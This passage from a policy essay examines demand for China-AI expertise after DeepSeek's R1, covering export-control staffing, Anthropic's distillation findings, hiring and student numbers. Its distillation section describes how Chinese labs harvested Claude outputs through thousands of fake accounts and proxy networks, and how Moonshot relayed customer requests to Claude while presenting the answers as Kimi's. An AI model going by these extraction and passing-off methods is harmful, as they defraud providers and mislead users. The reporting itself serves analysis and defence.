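It is unclear whether the hiring happened. On 29 July 2026 Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many it had replaced. She wrote that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also cited a loss of roughly 20 percent of staff, but that figure is for the whole Commerce Department. Bloomberg's source gave a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications as reasons why the bureau processed fewer licences.

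Elsewhere, the White House put more than 100 National Security Council staff on leave in May 2025, and the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees that July. Both totals cover every region and subject, so counting the China or technology specialists who lost their jobs would require lists of names and duties.

Congress has considered at least one new unit that might employ some China AI experts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, includes a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, a technology fellowship for the intelligence agencies and a task force to warn of a crisis over Taiwan. The first two could help combine China and technology expertise if the bill passes and Congress funds the staff.

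Security clearances limit who could fill such posts. The US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, which rules out Chinese researchers who trained or worked in the laboratories that officials want to understand. Citizens face the difficulty Helen Toner described because investigators have to consider whether a foreign government could pressure them through relatives, friends or business partners abroad. Investigators can still approve someone with such ties, but the process can be slow and uncertain. A person who knows engineers at DeepSeek may be the best judge of a claim about chips in Inner Mongolia, but may be denied access to the evidence because of those friendships. An uncleared specialist can still testify to Congress or write for a think tank, but only from public sources.

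### What happened to the advice

In April 2025 the House committee recommended that the federal government stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off government devices. Eight months later Congress imposed a narrower ban, on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. This is some evidence of the committee's influence, though banning a Chinese app was easy to agree on and cost American companies little.

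The same report urged controls on the H20, and the administration imposed a licence requirement that month. The report can't have started the process, because the committee's own announcement said the administration was already working to close the loophole for modified chips.

Another case is the affiliates rule of autumn 2025, which extended restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, career staff warned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, that the rule would be difficult to implement, though Bloomberg's source close to the bureau disputes this. Kessler went ahead. Within days China announced sweeping limits on American access to rare earth magnets, citing the rule as part of its justification, and Washington soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. The reported warning was about implementation, but the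 rule was suspended because of Beijing's reaction, and foreseeing that would have required someone who understood Chinese trade policy.

GAO also found that expert advice can be left out of ordinary licensing decisions. Other departments review applications and may agree to a licence only under certain conditions. GAO advised Commerce to consult them before changing or removing those conditions.

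The most telling case is DeepSeek's proposed addition to the Entity List, because the specialists had already made their decision. A joint committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, sometimes with the Treasury, decides on additions. Two people told Reuters that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the decisions. At least 75 of the entities were Chinese and worked on chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. One of the two people and others familiar with the matter said that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay.

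The sources are anonymous, but the public record fits their account. BIS added 465 entries to the list in 2023. At the end of July 2026, five months after the official's statement about the Blackwells, Warren wrote that BIS had added none since 9 October 2025. However, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reported that BIS had signalled an increase in regulatory activity.

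In the terms of the earlier model, China's conduct was plainly relevant and advice was available, but the advice could hardly influence the decision. Another expert on DeepSeek's chips would have made no difference, because several departments already agreed about DeepSeek. Kessler was reportedly worried about how Beijing would respond. A specialist he trusted, who could have told him which listings China would tolerate, might have got some of the hundred companies onto the list.

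## Demand at AI companies and policy research organisations

An AI company can act on a specialist's finding without waiting for a government. If Anthropic decides that a customer is really a Chinese laboratory, for example, it can close the account. It may also want to know what Chinese rivals will release next, whether Chinese police or soldiers are using its model, what to tell the US government about export controls, and whom to call at a Chinese developer if something goes wrong.

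### Tracing distillation to a laboratory

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says they used more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

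The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which hide a laboratory's requests among those of unrelated customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. A single request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts look suspicious when they all target the same narrow ability. Detecting that pattern with software requires no knowledge of China.

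Identifying the laboratory behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's public product plans. Someone who follows these companies could make such matches faster, though a patient investigator with translation software could probably make them too. DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer users away from those subjects, which a specialist in China's chatbot rules would have suspected at once.

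Anthropic made larger accusations later in the year. In June it wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of a distillation campaign, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates of that campaign. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February.

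| Date of claim | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
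| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in that report. By July, if Anthropic's counts are right, it was having 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. Some of the later traffic may have been forwarded from customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and its customers thought the answers came from Kimi. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in those days might have been testing Claude, so evaluators have good reason to run downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

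### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's numbers, which come from its private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a reply, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In it, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a widely adopted technique and said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. The article also mentioned the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors for using their books. None of this addresses the 25,000 fake accounts, and Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

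OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, it attributed DeepSeek's rapid progress to "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when Liu wrote.

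OpenAI was slower than the White House to accuse Moonshot of distillation. In July the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. About two months later, on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

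Even if every accusation is true, a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying can account for only a relatively small part of Kimi K3's quality, because the model places second or third in the world on some general rankings. Anthropic is reasoning from experiments on other models, and Interconnects from the quality of the finished product. Moonshot's engineers would know more than either. Better defences against distillation would widen the capability gap if Anthropic is right, but would have little effect on Moonshot if Interconnects is.

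### Using the findings in Washington

Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done after R1. Many people had taken the fast progress of DeepSeek and others as evidence that Chinese engineers could get round the controls by being inventive. Anthropic replied that much of the progress was copied and that copying on this scale also takes advanced chips, so a chip shortage would slow both legitimate training and distillation.

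The answer holds only if much of the progress was copied, and the point about chips is also open to question. Claude's answers come from the chips that serve Anthropic's customers, so a Chinese laboratory needs its own chips mainly for training on those answers. That need can be small, since DeepSeek trained six smaller models to reason like R1 with about 800,000 examples. Training a large model on 151 million exchanges would take far more chips, so the argument about chips fits Alibaba's campaign better than DeepSeek's early one. A chip shortage could also make copying more attractive, because copying takes less computing power than discovering the same methods.

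To judge the argument, a company needs an engineer who can estimate the computing power involved and someone who knows which chips each Chinese laboratory has. Both would work for an employer that has already taken a public position on the argument.

### Investigating state-linked misuse

Moonshot forwarded some requests to Claude from users whom Anthropic would never have accepted as customers. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally and supplied surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Some of the cameras were outside military sites and institutes affiliated with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. An investigator who didn't recognize those places could have mistaken the request for ordinary security work.

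Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. Sorting them requires knowing which institutes work for an army and which only share a city or a parent organisation with one that does. The same September report describes a Russian-speaking hacker who attacked Ukrainian and European governments, so a team of this kind needs to know about other regions as well as China.

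### Vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's advertisement for a *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* comes closest to a post for a China specialist. The analyst would track computing power, model releases, company funding and government policy in "strategically significant regions", read technical papers and financial disclosures in foreign languages, and brief officials and congressional staff. Candidates needed at least seven years' experience, and the salary was $265,000 to $295,000. The duties don't name China, but Mandarin is the only language mentioned in the advertisement.

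Anthropic first advertised the post around the end of January 2026, a year after R1. A second version, also circulating in February, offered $230,000 to $265,000 and required strong proficiency in Mandarin. By April, Anthropic instead wanted strong skills in Mandarin-language research methods and called reading ability "a strong plus". If the lower-paid version came first, Anthropic raised the pay by at least $30,000 and relaxed the language requirement within a few months. That would fit a shortage of good candidates or growing trust in translation software.

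Other posts have weaker language requirements. Anthropic advertised for an abuse investigator in January and treated fluency in Mandarin or Russian as an advantage. In April it advertised for a *Technical Influence Operations Threat Investigator* to detect propaganda and disinformation campaigns that misuse its models. A listing on the job site Talanto that appears to be for the same post describes Mandarin, Russian, Farsi and Arabic as optional. OpenAI's June listing for a *Technical Intelligence Analyst*, on a team that covers geopolitical risks, asks for programming skills but no foreign language.

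| Employer and post | Date in 2026 | Main duty | Mandarin | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, geopolitics analyst | January to April | Track rival countries' AI and brief officials | Research skills expected, reading a strong plus | Competitive |
| Anthropic, abuse investigator | January | Investigate misuse | Optional, as is Russian | Defensive |
| Anthropic, influence operations investigator | April | Find and stop influence campaigns | Apparently optional | Defensive |
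| OpenAI, technical intelligence analyst | June | Build tools for analysing abuse and other risks | Not mentioned | Defensive |

None of the four posts involves working with Chinese developers on safety. Only the geopolitics analyst would be employed mainly for knowledge of other countries' AI. In March, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed that vacancy alongside four jobs handling relations with American state governments.

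Searching OpenAI's job advertisements for the word "Mandarin" would give a misleading impression of its demand for China expertise. The company has advertised for a Mandarin-speaking account associate and account director for start-ups, but both are sales jobs in Singapore. Its July advertisement for a *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* describes a team with expertise in geopolitics, which may well include people who know China.

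Anthropic's choice of head of geopolitics also complicates any account of hiring after R1, because the company gave the job to someone it already employed. Paine is proficient in Mandarin and lectures on technology and US–China relations, according to *Thompson Paine*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography. But he joined Anthropic in early 2023, two years before R1, to build up its products and sales.

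These cases show that by early 2026 one leading American company was willing to pay well for knowledge of Chinese AI. They don't show that demand rose. That would require counting similar vacancies at the same companies before and after January 2025. OpenAI's intelligence team was already looking for outside knowledge before R1. In September 2024, the company was advertising for an analyst of global computing infrastructure to help shape its strategy. Anthropic had reasons other than R1 to hire a geopolitics analyst in 2026, including the distillation campaigns and its own growth.

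The tracking has produced at least one public warning. Ruberry reports that Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. The first public signs came six weeks earlier, in August, when Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking such a score is an engineer's job, but a China specialist would be more useful for judging what Z.ai would do with the model next.

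### Safety contacts with Chinese developers

In its February post, Anthropic says it shares technical evidence of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It mentions no contact with DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in track-two dialogues writes that think tanks, experts and companies kept up fairly active U.S.-China exchanges while official talks largely stalled. The participant was struck by how differently the two sides understood "AI safety", the kind of misunderstanding a specialist can prevent. This is one person's account, and companies that talk to Chinese developers may prefer to do so quietly. 80,000 Hours notes that some Western companies may avoid engaging with China because they fear how the media or politicians would react.

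The distillation dispute makes such contact harder. An Anthropic employee who called Moonshot about a safety problem would be representing the company that had accused Moonshot of fraud. In August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. The same post said that before any substantive talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

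### Research organisations

Research organisations are better placed to do cooperative work, and some were doing it before R1. By May 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had written a guide for organisers of track-two dialogues between the United States and China. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* focuses on dialogues that address catastrophic risks and in which most participants have technical backgrounds.

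The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, published a study of Chinese companies' safety commitments in the same month that DeepSeek released R1, so its researchers must have begun the work before the release. They found that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to have signed a set of international safety commitments that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had joined. They also warned against assuming that the other Chinese developers had not signed because they lacked interest.

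Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, had more to cover after R1. Its *AI Safety in China #19*, covering January to March 2025, was much longer than usual and came out late because staff were busy with an international summit in France and other research. By 2026 Concordia was also publishing quarterly reports on the risks of frontier models, and in July it released a new edition of its yearly survey, according to *AI Safety in China*. The late newsletter suggests that Concordia had more work than its existing staff could finish on time, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid for more staff. Staff lists, grants and fellowship numbers from before and after January 2025 would better show whether DeepSeek brought research organisations new posts.

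Think tanks can employ some people whom governments can't. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at Carnegie, Brookings, GovAI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's CSET to require a security clearance. Researchers from GovAI, CNAS and CSET have also given evidence to a commission that advises Congress on relations with China. But think tanks that work on national security may feel pressure to tell policymakers how to stay ahead of China. 80,000 Hours sees more room for neutral work on coordination at research groups that take a longer view.

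A think tank can also lose its access to China. In 2021 Beijing barred several European scholars and institutions, including MERICS, from travelling to China or doing business there. MERICS can still read Chinese documents, but working relationships are much harder to maintain from outside the country.

### Jobs inside China

Searches for DeepSeek and hiring mostly return coverage of demand for AI workers in China, rather than demand for expertise on Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* reported in February 2025 that applications for AI engineering jobs in China had risen 69.6 percent in the first week of the spring recruitment season. DeepSeek had 150 employees and was trying to fill 52 more positions, including machine learning researchers and user interface designers.

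None of this is demand for China specialists. DeepSeek wants people who can build models, and an engineer in Hangzhou doesn't earn more for knowing how China works, because the other applicants know it too. The 69.6 percent figure counts people looking for jobs, not companies offering them. A headhunter told the newspaper that demand had been rising since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so DeepSeek didn't start the boom.

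Chinese AI companies offer some safety and policy jobs. 80,000 Hours describes roles in technical safety research, legal and compliance work, and the in-house policy institutes at Tencent and Alibaba, which also represent the companies publicly on policy. People in these jobs might improve a company's testing or advise the government on standards. Or they might just help the company succeed by making its products more reliable or making it look more responsible. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders can rarely tell which teams have their leaders' support, and that a lab may not take safety seriously until after a well-publicized accident. People who hope to work for the American government later have another reason for caution, because Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are all under US trade restrictions.

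Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 illustrates both possibilities. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing them under the MIT licence. A safety researcher at Z.ai who argued for that delay would have given defenders two weeks they might not otherwise have had, but would also have helped Z.ai present the release as careful.

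## How many people can do the work

Suppose a Western safety institute hears that a lab in Hangzhou has postponed a model after testing it. Someone who reads Mandarin can find the lab's announcement, an engineer can work out which dangerous abilities the tests would detect, and someone who knows a researcher there can ask what went wrong. One person who can do all three is especially useful, because the researcher's reply may call for a technical follow-up question that a friend without the training wouldn't think to ask.

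In the earlier model, scarcity is N, the chance that nobody else would have given the same advice. N is high for anyone with this combination. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, a tenth read Chinese well, a tenth can judge a model's test results and a tenth have a contact at a Chinese laboratory. If these advantages were independent, only one applicant would have all three.

Chinese language skills, technical training and contacts in China often go together. A machine learning researcher who grew up in Beijing and earned a doctorate in California speaks Chinese, has the technical training and probably has some former classmates at Chinese companies. An American AI company can hire that person more easily than an intelligence agency can, because the agency needs staff with security clearances. An employer can also put a linguist, an engineer and a well-connected former diplomat in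 one office, but this costs more than hiring one person, and the diplomat's contacts may not want to talk to colleagues they don't know.

The 2021 headcount behind 80,000 Hours' estimate is too old and too small to show how many people can do the work. Student numbers give a rough idea of how many Americans are starting to learn the language and make contacts, which are two of the three advantages.

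### Americans studying in China

Most of the figures below come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), part of a yearly survey by the Institute of International Education. The last comes from Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026).

| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Chinese students in the US |
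|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 363,341 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 369,548 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 372,532 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 317,299 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 290,086 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 289,526 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 277,398 |
| 2024/25 | – | 265,919 |
| 2025/26 | – | 254,458 |

The number of Americans studying in China peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12 and was already falling before the pandemic, according to The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026). It collapsed with the pandemic and had recovered to only 15 percent of its 2018/19 level by 2023/24. DeepSeek had no part in this because it all happened before R1.

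When fewer students go to China, the resulting shortage of specialists appears years later. Moser, a former academic director with the study-abroad organisation CET, told the American broadcaster VOA in 2024 that the students lost since the pandemic would have been experienced China hands in ten years. On that timeline, the experienced people employers could hire in 2026 studied in China in the mid-2010s, when far more Americans went. The shortage should therefore be worst in the early 2030s.

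*America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) also predicts a critical shortage within a decade, as older specialists retire. The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit that promotes exchanges, published the report, and the US embassy in Beijing paid for it. Neither is a neutral judge of whether America needs more exchanges, but the fall in numbers does not depend on their opinion.

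The Open Doors count is a rough measure of the supply of specialists. Martel (2024), in *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China*, explains that it covers citizens and permanent residents who receive credit from their home university. It therefore misses Americans taking full degrees in China but includes undergraduates who go for a few weeks. USCET says most of the students are on short undergraduate programmes. Camp, in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, reports that American embassy staff contacted Chinese universities before January 2025 and found only 1,104 American students, though they may have missed students on short visits. Neither count measures how many of the students know anything about AI.

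Americans can also learn Mandarin at home or in Taiwan, which received a record number of American students in 2024/25. Someone trained in Taipei may read a Politburo document as well as someone trained in Beijing, but is less likely to know people at Chinese AI companies such as Moonshot. Enrolment in Mandarin courses in the United States or Britain would be an even rougher measure of how many people can do the work, because it includes beginners.

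Fellowships once took some of the more serious students to China, but USCET reports that in March 2026 the Fulbright and Boren fellowships and the State Department's Critical Language Scholarship were still suspended or closed for study on the mainland. Reopening them would produce more people with good Mandarin and Chinese contacts, but they would still have to learn about AI elsewhere. Since 2023 the Chinese government has subsidised American student visits of one to three weeks, but USCET doesn't expect these to add to the supply of experts soon.

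USCET's director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that the government "can't hire enough Americans with firsthand China experience". Her statement would be strong evidence of scarcity if it included the number of unfilled posts. Without that number, it is hard to reconcile with the loss of experienced staff at BIS.

Other countries may have a better supply of people who can do this work. China had 380,000 foreign students in 2024/25, according to an education ministry official quoted in the state-run China Daily (Zou, 2026, *China attracts 380,000 intl students as its global education appeal grows*). The latest Open Doors count of Americans studying in China, from a year earlier, would be less than half a percent of that total. A British or Singaporean institute that wants someone who has spent years in China doesn't have to depend on American universities.

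### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Outsiders can also get to know Chinese researchers who go abroad, so it matters how many do. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a joint study by Stanford University's Hoover Institution and Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up the 223 names on the papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records which institution an author gave on each publication. They found profiles for 211 of the people and institutions for 201.

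In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The percentages for US affiliations are shares of the authors whose institutions are known.

| Measure | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
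| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Of these, only Chinese institutions | 14 | 10 |

Over half of the authors with known careers have only Chinese institutions on record, so the main earlier finding still holds. But that share fell slightly, and the share with an American affiliation rose by five percentage points. The finding has therefore not sharpened, although the update says that the earlier findings hold and most have sharpened. The update also used a stricter rule for including authors, so these small changes may be due to the method.

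Missing records could matter more, because the update has no known institution for 85 of the 356 authors, or 24 percent, compared with 10 percent in 2025. The share who never left China would be 65 percent if all 85 had spent their careers there and 41 percent if none had. The higher end of that range is more plausible, because the authors without known institutions whom the first study examined had published little and were probably early in their careers.

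Most of those who went to the United States did not stay long. In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 had an American affiliation for only one year, and nine had one for five years or more. Johnston and Zegart report that nearly 70 percent of the 49 now work in China. Eleven of those now in China began their recorded careers in the United States and moved later, so "returned" does not quite describe the whole group. The update's similar figure of 70.3 percent covers everyone who had moved between countries, including those who never went to the United States, so it does not confirm the earlier figure.

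Some of the career histories look wrong. The 2025 study counts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, and it lists other authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex has probably combined different people whose names are spelled the same in Latin letters. The last row of the table also suggests errors in the records. Anyone who wrote all seven papers must have written the first five, so the two groups of 31 should be the same people. It is unlikely that four of them took their first foreign posts within about a year while working on DeepSeek's models.

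This kind of mix-up usually adds foreign institutions to someone's record, which would make the share who never left too low. But a student who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there would wrongly count as never having left. A researcher who reads Chinese could check doubtful cases by looking up the names in Chinese characters on university websites.

### Fewer shared careers

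Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) concludes from the first study that the United States must compete harder for AI researchers. The same data are also relevant to how outsiders can learn what DeepSeek is doing. Someone who shared an office with a DeepSeek engineer at an American university can send that engineer a message, but an outsider who has never been to China may never have met an engineer who has never left the country.

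A year abroad can be long enough to make a friend, though Zegart and Johnston doubt that it creates lasting ties. The number of DeepSeek authors with some American affiliation rose from 49 to 80, so there is no sign yet that the company has fewer people whom an American might know. The fall in student numbers is a better reason to expect fewer ties in future. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by almost a third between 2019/20 and 2025/26. Caixin's *Chinese Overseas Student Numbers Drop to a Decade Low* (2026) shows that departures to all destinations fell from 703,500 in 2019 to 570,600 in 2025.

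Specialists who already have friends in Chinese AI may also find it harder to meet them. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* mentions reports that a few prominent DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely. The sources are unnamed insiders, but if the reports are true, a specialist who used to see these people at conferences would have to go to China to see them. USCET says China has denied visas to some American scholars because of the nature of their work.

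### What weights, papers and AI tools can replace

Outsiders can now use published weights and papers to learn much of what they once needed a contact to find out. The V3 paper sorts its 197 authors by role: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. The R1 paper marks 18 people as core contributors. Anyone can use these lists to work out roughly how DeepSeek divides its staff and who matters most. But DeepSeek chooses when to publish, and the papers don't show what it is training next or which results it left out.

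Translation projects have a similar effect on the demand for people who can read Chinese. Once ChinaTalk has translated a Chinese panel discussion, thousands of people can read it, and one more reader of Chinese adds little to what they know. But translators have to choose what to translate, and a shortened version may leave out a passage that someone needs.

AI tools remove part of that limit because they can cheaply translate a whole transcript or a thousand policy documents. Tests of how well they understand such texts are less advanced. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) gave language models Chinese and English government policies and asked them to interpret clauses, propose solutions to problems and judge whether conduct complied with the rules. On the Chinese policies, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54 percent on clauses, 63 percent on solutions and 59 percent on compliance. Another language model judged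 whether its answers were right.

An analyst who relied on answers like these would make serious mistakes. But OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores probably understate how much a tool could help an analyst in late 2026. The test also covers only part of a specialist's work. A model that correctly explains what a clause requires of an AI developer may still be unable to predict whether any official will enforce it.

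Judging a translation can itself take expertise. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight language models' translations of passages from the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Sixteen native speakers of Chinese or Japanese, half of them professors and half graduate students in literature, judged separately whether a translation conveyed the cultural meaning of an expression and whether it read naturally. Literary Chinese differs greatly from a ministry's notice on data centres, but a fluent translation of either can mislead. A reader who knows no Chinese could catch some errors by asking a second model to check the first, though both models might miss the same allusion.

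Knowing whether a document matters is harder still. If a new Chinese plan calls for "independent and controllable" AI, a research tool could translate it, find earlier uses of the phrase and report that this one is stronger, as a junior China analyst used to do. To predict the plan's effects, someone has to know whether the issuing ministry controls any money, whether a more powerful ministry objects, and whether companies ignored the last such plan. A good tool might find some of that in budgets and news reports, but the rest may be known only to people in Beijing. USCET warns that censorship and political pressure increasingly affect China's media and official data too.

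### Which kinds of expertise became scarcer

Technical judgement of Chinese models became the easiest of the four kinds of expertise to replace. Demand for it rose after R1, but more engineers could also provide it. Only the political tests still require a China specialist.

Policy reading has split into two jobs. Translation and summary have become much easier to replace, and Anthropic's softer Mandarin requirement for its geopolitics analyst is at least consistent with that. Judging whether a policy will change anything has not become much easier, and people who do it well will be harder to find once the generation that studied in China before the pandemic retires. AI tools may let each of them do more work, so employers would need fewer.

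People who can trace chips, firms and money probably became scarcer relative to the need for them. Officials asked many more questions about DeepSeek's hardware while BIS lost licensing officers and senior managers who knew the field. AI tools can search Chinese company registers and tender notices faster than any analyst, but smugglers try to keep the important facts out of those records. Student counts don't measure how many of these investigators there are, so the evidence for a shortage comes mostly from departures at one agency.

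AI tools replace working relationships less than any other kind of expertise, and the student figures suggest that fewer people will have them in future. If employers want to know what Chinese laboratories don't publish, these relationships have become scarcer relative to need, though Anthropic and OpenAI hardly ask for such contacts in their known vacancies. An organisation that did want them in 2027 would do best to look for someone who lived in China before 2020, or for a Chinese researcher who already knows the people it wants to reach.

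## How the argument between competition and cooperation shifted

After R1, Amodei concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, from early 2025, also started from the belief that the American lead was thinner than people had thought, but concluded that an international agreement mattered more than ever. So a government needs specialists who can trace chips if it wants to defend a lead, and specialists who know what Beijing would accept if it wants an agreement.

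### Three views of a thin lead

In January 2025, Amodei thought that a country only just ahead must work harder to stay there. By September 2026, he also wanted the lead so that democracies could slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the AI industry to control its speed, and he argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows before Chinese projects that have not slowed overtake them. Qian quotes him as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible" so that American companies have room to be careful.

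Qian asked people in Washington who held this view how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better, in which case it would never be time to slow down. Someone on Amodei's side could answer that a lead is useful without a target, since seven months allow more caution than four. But the extra months make people safer only if a company or a government uses them to be more careful.

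Advocates of cooperation can reply that a seven-month lead allows only one six-month delay. A year later, a developer may have a more dangerous model and no lead left. If Chinese developers delayed too, it could wait each time without falling behind. Chinese leaders also favour cooperation, at least in public. In September 2026, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. They have other motives too. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing was trying to gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. A country that is behind also gains from any agreement that slows only the leader.

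The strongest objection to cooperation is that a small lead makes cheating worthwhile. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training frontier models, and China secretly continues. Inspectors would have about three years to notice before China caught up if it had started three years behind, but only about seven months if it had started seven months behind. Few engineers are working on the tools inspectors would need.

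The thin US lead also affects whether China wants an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. If China accepted limits on both sides, it would be giving up a contest it thinks it could win, while a country with no hope of winning would have little to lose. McGuire still considers talks worthwhile because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

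A third view is that the two countries are pursuing different goals in AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast with Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, examines why their strategies differ. RAND's finding that Beijing talks less about artificial general intelligence and more about uses in industry is consistent with this view. If so, the capability gap measures China against an American goal. Qian similarly complains that people in Washington take China's other strengths as signs that it is catching up at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

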